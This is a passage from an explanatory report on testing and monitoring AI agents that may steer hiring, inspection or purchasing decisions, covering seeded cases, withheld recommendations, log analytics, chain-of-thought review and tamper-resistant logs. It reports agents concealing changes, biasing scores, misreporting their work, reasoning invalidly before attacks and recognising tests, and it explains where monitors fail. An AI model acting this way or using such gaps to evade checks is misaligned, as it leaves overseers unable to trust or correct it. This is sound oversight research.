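Both versions depend on records of violations, and those records depend on where people look. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that if police stop people from one neighbourhood more often, their records will overstate crime there, and a model that learns from those records will send more police back. An agent that learns from its own inspections could similarly overstate violations at the restaurants it inspects most and send more inspectors back to them.

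### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit and select the riskiest for manual checks. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the officials who carried out the checks received no explanation of why an applicant had scored highly. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud or ordered them to repay benefits, often in sums that ruined them. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

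The model was only one of the causes. A separate human anti-fraud team investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agencies. Officials also applied the law so harshly that a missing signature could cost a family a full year's benefit. But the model helped determine whose paperwork officials examined, and therefore which families could lose benefits over small mistakes that went unnoticed in other files.

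A table of selection rates by nationality would have exposed part of the problem. If the tax authority had checked 3% of Dutch applicants and 9% of the others, with thousands in each group, the difference would have been clear within months after the model was introduced. The tax authority had the selection records and each applicant's nationality, so its analysts could have made the table in 2013. The Dutch data protection authority could have demanded the records. In July 2020, it published its findings that the use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The parents could not have made the comparison, since each knew only about their own case.

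Hit rates would have been less useful and might have helped to defend the model. If officials count a missing signature as a violation, they will find violations in many of the files they open, and the model will look accurate. Somebody would have had to reread the files to separate fraud from honest mistakes.

Whether this counts as steering depends on whose knowledge matters. The people who built the model knew that it used nationality. The officials who handled the cases did not know why they had been sent those particular families' files, and Parliament could not see the pattern.

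### Finding out about the cases nobody selected

An AI agent that helps choose whom to hire or inspect also helps decide which cases will produce evidence about its own mistakes. A company sees how the people it hires perform, but rarely learns whether those it rejected would have done well. Enforcement has the opposite gap, because an inspectorate learns about the restaurants it visits but almost nothing about those that seemed safe enough to skip.

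An institution can estimate what the agent misses by also checking a few cases at random, regardless of their scores. Suppose a food-safety agency has 5,000 restaurants that the agent did not recommend, and it inspects 200 of them at random. If inspectors find violations at 10 of them, the agency can estimate that about 5% of the 5,000, or 250 restaurants, are breaking the rules. The 95% interval is wide, from about 120 to 450 restaurants. But if eight of the ten are in the north, the agency has a reason to ask why the agent sends so few inspectors there.

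*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2023) found that the US tax service audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, although it did not use race to select returns. Most of the gap arose among people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. The researchers used results from the service's existing random audits to simulate other ways of choosing among those claimants. Selecting the returns with the most unpaid tax would not have led to more audits of Black taxpayers, but trying to minimise the number of audits that found nothing tended to do so. An agency that rewards its AI agent for a high hit rate could unintentionally create a similar disparity.

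An employer can interview a random sample of applicants the agent rejected, mixed in with applicants it recommended, without telling the interviewers which are which. If interviewers want to hire 12 of 40 recommended applicants and 11 of 40 rejected ones, the agent's choices are adding little that they value. The interviews take time, and a good interview does not guarantee a good employee, but the employer gets an answer within weeks. If it hires some of those 11 people, it can later compare their work with that of colleagues the agent recommended. Randomly withholding the agent's advice is a different test, which measures its influence on the recruiters.

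## Tests placed inside the decision process

An office's records show how often officials agree with an agent, but not what they would have decided without it. Associated Press (2019) described a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, where the court was trying out a computer-generated risk score. The court commissioner said "I think it's a close call", then released the defendant without bail and said he would go along with the score. The transcript would read the same whether the score influenced him by settling a real doubt or he was already leaning towards release.

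Collecting more records does not show how much an agent changes decisions. Suppose officials in two purchasing offices sign what their agent recommends in 95% of cases. Without the agent, the first office would have chosen the recommended bidder in 94% of cases, and the second in only 60%. The agent has changed about one award in a hundred in the first office and about a third in the second, but the logs look identical. To tell the offices apart, someone has to deliberately change part of the process and observe the effect on awards.

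### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a made-up case with a known right answer, placed among real ones to test the reviewers or the agent. In the purchasing office, two experienced buyers could write a tender and five bids, and agree which bid should win. A colleague then sends the bids through the usual channel, so the agent files and scores them like any others. To test the officials as well, the office replaces the agent's memo in some of these cases with one that recommends the wrong bid. Someone outside the process cancels any resulting order before it reaches a supplier.

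Ten such cases a month would give the office 60 in six months. If officials reject 48 of 60 flawed memos, their true detection rate is probably between 68% and 88%. If the agent picks the right bid in all 60, its error rate on such cases could still be as high as 6%, or 12 bad awards a month.

Airports have long tested their staff this way. In threat image projection, software inserts a recorded X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener notices. Under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who miss too many of these images and make them pass a test before they resume work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reported that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted images. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so the extra images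 may also help screeners stay alert, and the feedback may motivate them. The study did not measure whether screeners caught more real weapons as a result.

It did find a weakness in the test. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the realistic ones.

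An agent might also recognise a made-up tender, and some models' output does mention that the task may be a test. The office can make seeded cases harder to recognise by building them from real tenders that are a few years old, with new names, dates and amounts.

Medical researchers have planted wrong advice to see whether doctors notice it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Training in AI may not prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with invented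 patients and 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those given sound advice.

Seeded cases need a clear right answer, but an agent can most easily change the winner when bids are close. The office can test close cases by submitting the same two bids twice, some weeks apart, with the suppliers' names exchanged the second time. This works without knowing which bid is better, because the names should make no difference. Suppose the office tests 40 pairs of bids and the agent changes its preferred bid in 12 of them. In 11 of those 12, it favours whichever bid carries the long-standing supplier's name. If the name did not matter, a split that lopsided in the supplier's favour would occur only about once in 300 tries.

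### A second team without the agent

The office can also have a second team decide some real cases without the agent and compare the team's choices with the actual awards. The team should not see the agent's memo or know who won. It also needs the original bids from the mail server, because it could not tell from the agent's shortlist whether the agent had left out a good bid.

Competent buyers disagree, so the office needs to know how often two teams reach different answers when neither uses the agent. If they differ in 15% of cases, a difference of 17% between the second team and the official awards is little cause for concern. The direction of the disagreements matters more. Suppose the long-standing supplier wins the official award in 12% of cases where the second team chose someone else, and loses it in 2% of cases where the second team chose that supplier. The agent may have added 10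 percentage points to the supplier's win rate. Rotating officials between the two teams at random would help to rule out one team liking the supplier more.

Because both teams judge the same bids, this comparison needs fewer cases than one between separate groups of awards. With the disagreements above, about 110 cases would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If a full comparison of bids takes three hours, that is 330 hours of work. No supplier gains or loses a contract because of the test, since only the official decision counts.

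### Recommendations withheld at random

A withheld recommendation is a real case, chosen at random, that people decide without seeing the AI's advice. For a given supplier, the agent's influence is then the difference between two win rates:

influence = win rate with the recommendation shown − win rate with the recommendation withheld

The agent should finish its memo in every case before a separate program decides whether the official will see it. Otherwise the agent could behave differently when it knows the official will read the memo. The program stores the hidden memos, so the office can later check how often officials chose the recommended bid without having read the recommendation. Officials who don't see the memo need all the bids received. If the agent has already cut ten bids to three, its shortlist affects both groups, and the test won't measure that part of its influence.

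The number of awards needed in each group is approximately:

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two win rates. The office sets *z*₁ at 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no influence, and *z*₂ at 0.84, which gives it an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a difference of the stated size. If the supplier wins 20% of awards without the recommendation and 30% with it, *n* is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290 awards in each group. At 200 awards a month, the office would need three months to fill both groups.

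| Win rate withheld → shown | Awards per group, equal split | Months, equal split | Months, withholding one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 30% | 290 | 3 | 7 |
| 20% → 26% | 770 | 8 | 20 |
| 20% → 23% | 2,940 | 29 | 78 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of awards needed, so this test is a poor early warning of slow drift. A supplier whose share grows by half a percentage point a month would gain 3 points in six months, but the office would need more than two years to confirm an effect of that size. The test is better suited to large effects, or to organisations that make thousands of similar decisions a month.

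### The Dane County trials

Dane County's courts used this design to test the Public Safety Assessment, the risk score mentioned above. The score uses age and criminal history to estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and comes with a recommendation on bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that staff calculated the score for every case but printed it for the judge only when the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see the pending numbers, so they could not choose which group a case fell into.

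In the first year's 1,891 cases, providing the score seemed to change very little. The judge released about 75% of defendants without cash bail in both groups. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) also compared each decision with the score's recommendation, including those the judge never saw. The judge's decisions matched 69.9% of the hidden recommendations and 75.5% of the visible ones.

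The total stayed the same because two changes cancelled out. When the score recommended cash bail, seeing it raised the judge's use of cash bail from 43% to 52%. When it recommended release without payment, seeing it lowered the use of cash bail from 15% to 11%. An office that counted only one supplier's wins could miss these changes, so it should also compare how often decisions match the agent's recommendation when it is shown and when it is hidden. A log of only the visible recommendations can mislead, because the judge went against about a quarter of them and matched the rest, but most of those matches would have happened anyway.

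Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the score made no significant difference to two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and releasing without bail someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

The full trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that commissioners' decisions shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released without payment when the commissioner could see the score, compared with 58% when it was hidden. Yet across all defendants, 28% of those whose scores were visible and 27% of those whose scores were hidden were involved in new criminal activity, and neither missed court dates nor days in jail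 differed significantly between the groups. Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score predicted behaviour poorly in Dane County and that bail deterred few people.

### Trials with language models

The effects of language models have varied widely in recent trials, and some trials have found none. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants chose how much of a possible £97 prize to give to charity, and neither a conversation with ChatGPT nor one with another person changed the amount. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable change in physicians' decisions when a chatbot assisted with the consultation, but the trial looked for changes in their clinical notes and might have missed a small one.

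*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. From 16,877 papers whose authors accepted limited use of language models in reviewing, the researchers randomly moved a tenth to reviewers who had to work without one. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers in that tenth and 26.5% of the others. However, even the more permissive rule allowed reviewers to use a model only to understand papers and polish their own text, and in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of the reviewers who had to work without a model said they had used one anyway.

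The purchasing office could have the same problem, since an official who cannot see the agent's memo can paste the bids into a chatbot. If officials did this in a fifth of the withheld cases, and the chatbot favoured the same supplier as the agent, a true effect of 10 points would look like 8, and the office would need about 470 awards per group instead of 290.

A less demanding design asks people to decide first, then shows them the advice and lets them change their minds. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 dermatology physicians this way. Over 736 decisions, seeing the advice raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Wrong advice was more persuasive when physicians thought a cited source supported it. They gave up a right answer in 15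 of 23 such cases, but in only 2 of 25 when they did not.

The purchasing office could ask officials to record a provisional winner before they open the memo, then compare that choice with the final one for each award. But writing down a choice may make an official more reluctant to change it, so the office could underestimate the agent's influence on officials who normally read the memo first.

Officials may also rely on an agent more as they get used to it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials had addressed this kind of change. In one of their models, people follow advice more often the more of it they have recently seen. Suppose advice changes 6% of awards when officials first see it, and constant use raises that to 14%. If the office withholds half the recommendations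 during a test, officials develop only half of that added reliance, and the test would measure an effect of about 10 points. If it withholds one in ten, the test would measure about 13.

Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning decision-makers, instead of cases, to get the advice or not. Some always get it, some never do, and others start or stop on staggered dates. Comparing those who have just stopped with those who never started would show whether using the tool has weakened people's own judgement. Their illustration has 20 decision-makers over five periods, so the purchasing office, with four officials, is too small for this design.

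### Replacing the model

The office can give one branch a different model and compare its awards with another branch's, or rerun old cases on a second model without affecting live decisions. For a rerun, it needs the bids and instructions exactly as the agent received them. It should also rerun the original agent several times, because a model can give different answers to the same question. If the agent changes its recommendation in 6% of cases and the second model disagrees with it in 7%, the difference between the models is small. If the long-standing supplier wins 52 of 200 cases with the current agent and 41 with the second model, someone should reread the cases where the models disagree.

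Ben-Michael and colleagues reran the Dane County cases on Llama 3, an open language model. It would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judge did. But the model received only the information behind the risk score, while the judge also had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from the lawyers, so the missing information may explain some of the difference.

Two sound models can also disagree. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) gave language models legal cases from experiments on judges. Most of the models, like human judges generally, were constrained more by a strict rule than by a flexible standard, but GPT-4.1 always followed the standard and never the rule. The study used invented cases partly because real court opinions may have been in the models' training data. A purchasing office that publishes its awards has the same problem, since a newer model's training data might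 include the winners.

Agreement between models is weak evidence against bias because the models may share the same bias, such as a preference for machine-written text, and models from the same company may also share training data. A rerun shows only what another model would have recommended, so to estimate the effect on awards, the office also needs to know how often officials follow the recommendation.

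### Asking the agent what it changed

The cheapest test is to ask the agent. In the simulation described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed a hidden change only after the project lead asked direct questions about it. The purchasing office could require written answers before every award:

- How many bids arrived, and which did you exclude?
- Did you use the approved weights without any change?
- Does the purchase order differ from the terms the official approved?

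The office can check each answer against the mail server, the scores or the supplier's copy. A question like "Did you treat all bidders fairly?" would be much less useful, because an agent can say yes and nobody can easily prove it wrong. Asking in every case also avoids revealing which awards the office finds suspicious.

An agent that conceals a change may also lie about it, so its denial proves little until someone has checked a sample of its work. An honest answer can also miss an error, since an agent that scores missing figures as zero would truthfully say it used the approved weights. Still, it is much easier to prove that an agent gave a false answer about the number of bids than that it biased a quality score by three marks.

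### Deciding what counts as a better award

If withholding recommendations shows that the agent has influence, the office still has to test for divergence by comparing the awards with what its principals want. The principals should write down what they want before the test begins, so that the results cannot affect it. For example, they might want the lowest cost over three years among bids that meet the specification, but be willing to pay up to 5% more for delivery within a week. Someone who does not know which group each award came from can then judge awards from both groups by that standard.

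In Dane County, the researchers tracked new crimes, missed court dates and days in jail as well as bail decisions, so they could distinguish influence on decisions from improvement in them. If they had recorded only bail decisions, supporters and critics could each have cited the 13-point drop in releases without payment as evidence.

### The cost and fairness of withholding advice

Of the five tests, only withholding advice and replacing the live model can change who gets a real contract. The stakes were higher in Dane County, where whether a case number was odd or even partly determined if a high-risk defendant had to pay for release.

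Such a trial is defensible mainly because nobody yet knows which group will be better off. That was true in Dane County, where Griffin and colleagues found neither the benefits the county had hoped for nor any harm. This defence would not apply to a tool already backed by good evidence, such as one that reliably catches unsafe products. An office could exempt safety-critical purchases from the trial, but it would then learn nothing about the agent's influence on them.

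The purchasing office can reduce the unfairness by randomising whole tenders, so that officials judge all the bidders for a contract in the same way. An employer could randomise by vacancy instead of by applicant, though it would need more applicants for the same precision. Both could say in the tender notice or job advertisement that people decide a random share of cases without AI advice. Withholding one recommendation in ten also affects fewer people. To detect a rise from 20% to 30%, the office would decide about 145 awards without advice instead of 290, but would have to wait seven months instead of three.

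*End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a county memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), announced that from January 2020 staff would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody. The summary of the trial's final results is dated January 2024. If the county had kept withholding the score in one case in ten, it could also have learned whether commissioners came to rely on it more during those four years.

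## Traces in the agent's own records

A trial like Dane County's can take years, but from the first day an office can record every file its agent opens and every score it writes. Security teams have long searched similar records for employees who steal data or sabotage systems, a practice called insider-threat analytics. Researchers designed these methods to monitor people, so an office has to adapt them for an AI agent.

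### Baselines and combined scores

An analyst first builds a baseline for each employee from features such as login times, files opened, data copied and messages sent to outside addresses. A z-score measures how far a day departs from it:

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the day's count, *μ* is the employee's average and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the count usually varies. If an official opens 30 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 8, and opens 62 on Tuesday, *z* is 4. The analyst then looks at the official's peer group, because everyone on the team may have opened 60 files that day to prepare an annual tender.

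Some changes don't show up in counts, so *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) also describes flagging first-time events, such as an account reading a dataset it has never read. Another of its methods learns the usual order of actions and flags unlikely sequences. In the purchasing office, that method might catch an agent that scored a bid before opening it.

A single odd count is rarely worth an investigation, so analysts combine scores. A simple method adds *k* z-scores and divides the sum by √*k*. An official who scores 2 on files, 2 on data copied and 2 on outside messages gets 6/√3, or about 3.5. Chance would produce a score of 2 or more on any one feature about one day in 44, but a combined score that high only about one day in 3,800. The 3,800 figure assumes that the features vary independently, but a busy day tends to raise all of them. If each pair has a correlation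 of 0.5, chance would produce the same total about one day in 140.

Google has used a more elaborate system since 2018, described in *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024). It compares a person's role, team and meetings with those of the people who usually open the same file or database. An engineer who opens a chip design belonging to a team she has never worked with would get a high anomaly score. The system ignores unusual events shared by several people with similar colleagues, since these usually have a business reason, and groups the rest by person. In tests that mixed simulated attacks with real activity, it caught attackers with a daily false alarm rate below 0.01% per person, or fewer than ten a day among 100,000 employees. Kantchelian and colleagues accept that such a strict threshold misses more attacks.

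### The CERT dataset

Few researchers can test their methods on Google's logs, so most use the CERT Insider Threat Dataset, which contains synthetic records from Carnegie Mellon University. According to *Insight-LLM* (2025), version 4.2 covers 1,000 invented employees over 18 months and includes 32.8 million logins, file accesses, emails and other activities. Experts inserted 7,316 abnormal actions for 70 insiders, about one in every 4,500 activities. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) notes that version 6.2 has only 5 insiders among 4,000 users. In one of the dataset's scenarios, an employee downloads keystroke-logging software and carries it to his supervisor's computer on a thumb drive. No scenario involves an employee quietly changing the outcome of a decision.

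Existing methods average an F1 score of 0.99 on this dataset, according to *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026). A score of 1 means that a method flags every insider and nobody else. The average falls to 0.83 on the dataset from *Chimera* (2025), in which language models play the employees. Kantchelian and colleagues argue that the normal activity in CERT is too predictable, because its creators generated it by random sampling, so the same methods would raise more false alarms in a real company.

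The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. *ADSAGE* (2020) notes that one of the highest scores came from a small part of the data and relied on knowing that an employee later quit, which no analyst could have known at the time. Another method caught 86% of threats but also flagged 20% of normal activity. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026), which mistakenly describes CERT as real company data, cut false alarms from about 80 a day to 6 by combining several kinds of evidence. A stricter setting raised fewer than one false alarm a day but detected almost nobody.

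### When the insider is an AI agent

Much of the behaviour that gives away a human insider is normal for an agent. It logs in at 3 a.m. because it works all night, and it opens hundreds of files because the office asked it to. If it has favoured one supplier since its first day, that preference is part of its baseline and won't show up as a change.

Several copies, or instances, of an agent may also share one account. Suppose 12 instances together open 600 files a day, with a standard deviation of 30. If one of them opens 50 more than usual, the account's z-score is only 1.7. If the office logs each instance separately and they vary independently, that instance's standard deviation is about 9, and its z-score is almost 6.

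Comparing the instances with one another is less useful, because they run the same model and probably share its flaws. Google's filter for discarding common events relies on several people being harder to compromise than one. If all 12 instances opened the same irrelevant file, a similar filter could discard the event as ordinary business.

A model update can make the old baseline useless. Before switching, the office can run the new version on a month of past cases and build a new baseline from those logs. It should also compare the two baselines. If the old version checked the long-standing supplier's delivery record in 5% of cases and the new one checks it in 40%, someone should find out why before the new version handles a live tender.

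An agent is easier to monitor than an employee in one respect, because the office can require a case number for everything the agent does, while analysts seldom know which task an employee was doing when she opened a file. The office also has to know which actions are the agent's. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) argues that an unapproved AI agent can't be identified by its behaviour alone, or by a connection to an AI service alone, since an ordinary chatbot makes the same connection. The paper's detector looks for both together. Without such a check, an official could run his own agent and its actions would appear in the logs under his name.

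General searches for unusual behaviour have a poor record. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that "we never really succeeded at that", and that hand-written rules for known threats worked better. An office should therefore start with a short list of specific signs.

### Signs to look for in the logs

| Indicator | Example in the purchasing office | Log fields needed |
|---|---|---|
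| Scope that grows without a recorded decision | The agent starts to approve contract changes | Permissions by date, who granted them, the written decision, first use of each tool |
| Data that the task did not need | It reads old complaints about one bidder while scoring prices | Case number, instance, file opened, time |
| Contact with parties outside the task | It emails a company that has not bid | Recipient or web address, message, case number, list of bidders |
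| Effort out of proportion to the request | It takes 50 times the usual number of steps on a small order | Steps, files and running time per case, type and value of the order |
| A report that does not match the logs | The memo compares ten bids, but the agent opened eight | Every version of the report, every action and its result |

Agents often gain permissions by accident. An engineer might give the agent access to the finance system to fix a fault, then forget to remove it. Once a week, the office can compare the agent's permissions with the approved list and look for a dated decision behind each difference. It should also record when the agent first uses each permission, since access that nobody noticed for a year may begin to matter when the agent uses it.

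Reading extra files may only mean that the agent is thorough, so the office should check whether the agent treats suppliers differently. If it looks up past deliveries for 60% of the long-standing supplier's bids and 10% of its rivals', it is judging them on different evidence. The office should also compare the agent's messages to each bidder. An agent may properly ask a bidder to supply a missing figure, but the office should know if it gives only some bidders that chance.

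### When the report and the logs disagree

The last indicator in the table is probably the most useful because it needs no baseline, so a single contradiction between a memo and the logs is enough to justify a question. A reviewer or a simple program can divide the memo into claims and check the logs for the action that supports each one. If the memo compares ten bids, the logs should contain ten successful file reads. If it rejects a bidder for lacking a safety certificate, the agent should have opened the page where the certificate would be.

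This check could also reveal the unreadable tables behind the slow drift described at the beginning. The memo ranks every bid, but the logs show extraction errors. If those errors affect 15% of rivals' bids and 2% of the long-standing supplier's, they are a likely explanation for the supplier's growing share.

Some mismatches are harmless. The agent may have used a copy of a file that another instance had already opened, or a program may have logged a failed read as successful because the read returned a blank page. Matching records can still hide a problem. If the agent gives a bidder 83 for quality when 80 would be fair, the log and the memo will both contain 83.

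### How experts rank the signs

Bollinger and colleagues asked experts which behavioural signs are most reliable. They grouped the signs into timing, decision-making and output, meaning what a system produces and how well that fits its task. The experts trusted output most and timing least, since an AI system could easily imitate human working hours. They also thought unusual decision-making was hard to see in a single step but clearer across a whole operation.

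Among signs in an agent's output, the experts singled out doing far more than a task requires and applying great skill to a trivial goal. One said a human attacker might disguise a single function in a program, while an AI system might disguise the entire codebase.

The ranking is based on only 3 of the paper's 14 interviews, and nobody has tested it on real incidents. The experts were considering how to tell an AI system acting alone from a person misusing one, mainly in cyberattacks. A purchasing office wants its agent to read every page of every bid, so thoroughness is suspicious only if it is unusual for that agent and that type of order. The low rating for timing applies to the pace of activity, so late renewal memos for some suppliers would still be a useful sign.

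### The agent's written reasoning

Many models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal why an agent did something. For example, the agent may log only a quality score of 83 but write in its chain of thought that the supplier would lose its contract if the score were lower. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one AI model to review another's actions and reasoning. The reviewing model can read far more than the office's officials could, but somebody still has to deal with its alerts.

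The agent's written reasoning may be incomplete, because a model can do some of its work without writing it down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without any written working, compared with about 6 minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Scoring a bid is a different task, but adding three marks for a familiar supplier seems unlikely to need much written working.

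A model may also record a bad reason for its actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines a case in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people during a test. In replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. If a purchasing agent writes that it rejected a bid for late delivery, the office should check the delivery date.

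These limits may grow. The institute's May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI was likely to change. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In the institute's tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that checked only their actions. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that smarter models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, but it relies on two measures it calls imperfect.

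An office may not be able to read an agent's reasoning at all. Bollinger and colleagues explain that vendors who supply an agent as part of a commercial product keep the records from the model itself and give clients a filtered view. The office would have to negotiate access to those records before signing the contract.

### Covert abilities and evaluation awareness

Anthropic argues in its August 2026 risk report that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". If that is right, a model that was deliberately steering decisions would probably leave signs in its reasoning or actions. According to thezvi's summary of the evidence, the models did badly in tests of reasoning opaquely, leaving things out of their chain of thought, disguising actions and choosing when to misbehave. He thought Anthropic's claim was probably true for now, though he doubted the value of some of the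 evidence.

Repeated interference would give a monitor more chances to catch an agent. Suppose an agent alters 12 awards a month and its written reasoning reveals this in 5% of them. If the cases are independent, a monitor that reads all the reasoning and misses nothing has a 46% chance of finding at least one revealing case in the first month and a 95% chance within five months. But the cases may not be independent. An agent that never writes down its preference for a supplier would leave no sign of it in its reasoning, however many awards it altered.

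The UK AI Security Institute's December findings cast doubt on how much developers can learn from such tests. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. A model that suspects a test might behave better than it would in real use, or hide an ability the test is meant to measure. METR had already raised this concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and also pointed to mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

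A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that thought, so figures that link the awareness to the model's choices are more informative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used readings from inside the model to connect its awareness of a test to a choice it made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

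The 96% figure makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence about Mythos 5.2, but it does not refute Anthropic's claim, which concerned Mythos 5 and an internal model as they stood in July. How much weaker the evidence is depends on how often the model also suspects a test during real work. If it suspects a test in 96% of genuine tenders too, the suspicion cannot help it distinguish them from tests. An office that can read its agent's reasoning could make this comparison with its own seeded cases. If the agent mentions a possible test in 30% of seeded tenders and 5% of real ones, the office should trust its seeded results less.

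### Keeping the logs out of the agent's reach

If the agent writes its own log, checking its report against the log only compares two things the agent wrote. An agent that can edit the log could remove evidence deliberately, or delete old entries because someone asked it to free up disk space. The office should record each action in the software that connects the agent to its tools, and send the entries to storage that the agent's account cannot write to. Bollinger and colleagues note that the operating system can also record file access and the programs an agent starts, and that these records resist tampering even if the agent changes its own log.

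A hash chain makes later changes easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a program computes from some data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry *e*ₙ gets a hash that also depends on the one before it:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ)

If each log entry's hash is computed from its contents and the previous entry's hash, changing entry 40 changes its hash and every later one. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute them all, so the office should save the latest hash each day on a system that neither the agent nor its administrators can change.

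Even complete logs are useful only if someone searches them well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for tests with accidental internet access, which used an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts that included a fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that this scan flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. A purchasing office could test its search by planting a few known contradictions in a copy of the logs and counting how many the search finds.

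### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under Article 26, deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law sets a different period. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed and market them under their own name.

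The Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they moved it from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Annex III covers hiring and decisions about public benefits but not purchasing, so logging would probably be voluntary for the purchasing office. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it does only preparatory work and does not materially influence decisions. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, such as an agent that ranks job applicants.

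For most high-risk systems, the Act describes what the logs must make possible but does not list the fields they need. An employer that wants to compare its agent's reports with what the agent did should therefore specify those fields in the contract. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also a short time for noticing slow drift. In the purchasing office, the long-standing supplier's share took a year to rise from 20% to 26%. An office that kept its logs for only six months would by then have deleted those from the first half of the year, and could not check whether the extraction errors had been there from the start.

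## What complaints, appeals, tips and public records reveal

People who give tips uncover more fraud than auditors or monitoring software do. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, internal audits 15% and automated monitoring 3%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. The median fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the median loss was $104,000.

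The survey includes only frauds that somebody found. ACFE asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Nobody knows how many frauds went unnoticed, or whether tips would have uncovered 43% of those. The figure for software is also low partly because only 49% of the victim organisations had proactive data monitoring. But even if automated monitoring made all its discoveries at those organisations, it found only about 6% of their cases.

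### Who could notice an agent's influence

A fraud tip often starts when somebody sees a colleague do something wrong, such as approving an invoice for goods that never arrived. When an agent gives one bidder three extra marks, coworkers can't see it happen. People are more likely to notice a result that makes no sense to them.

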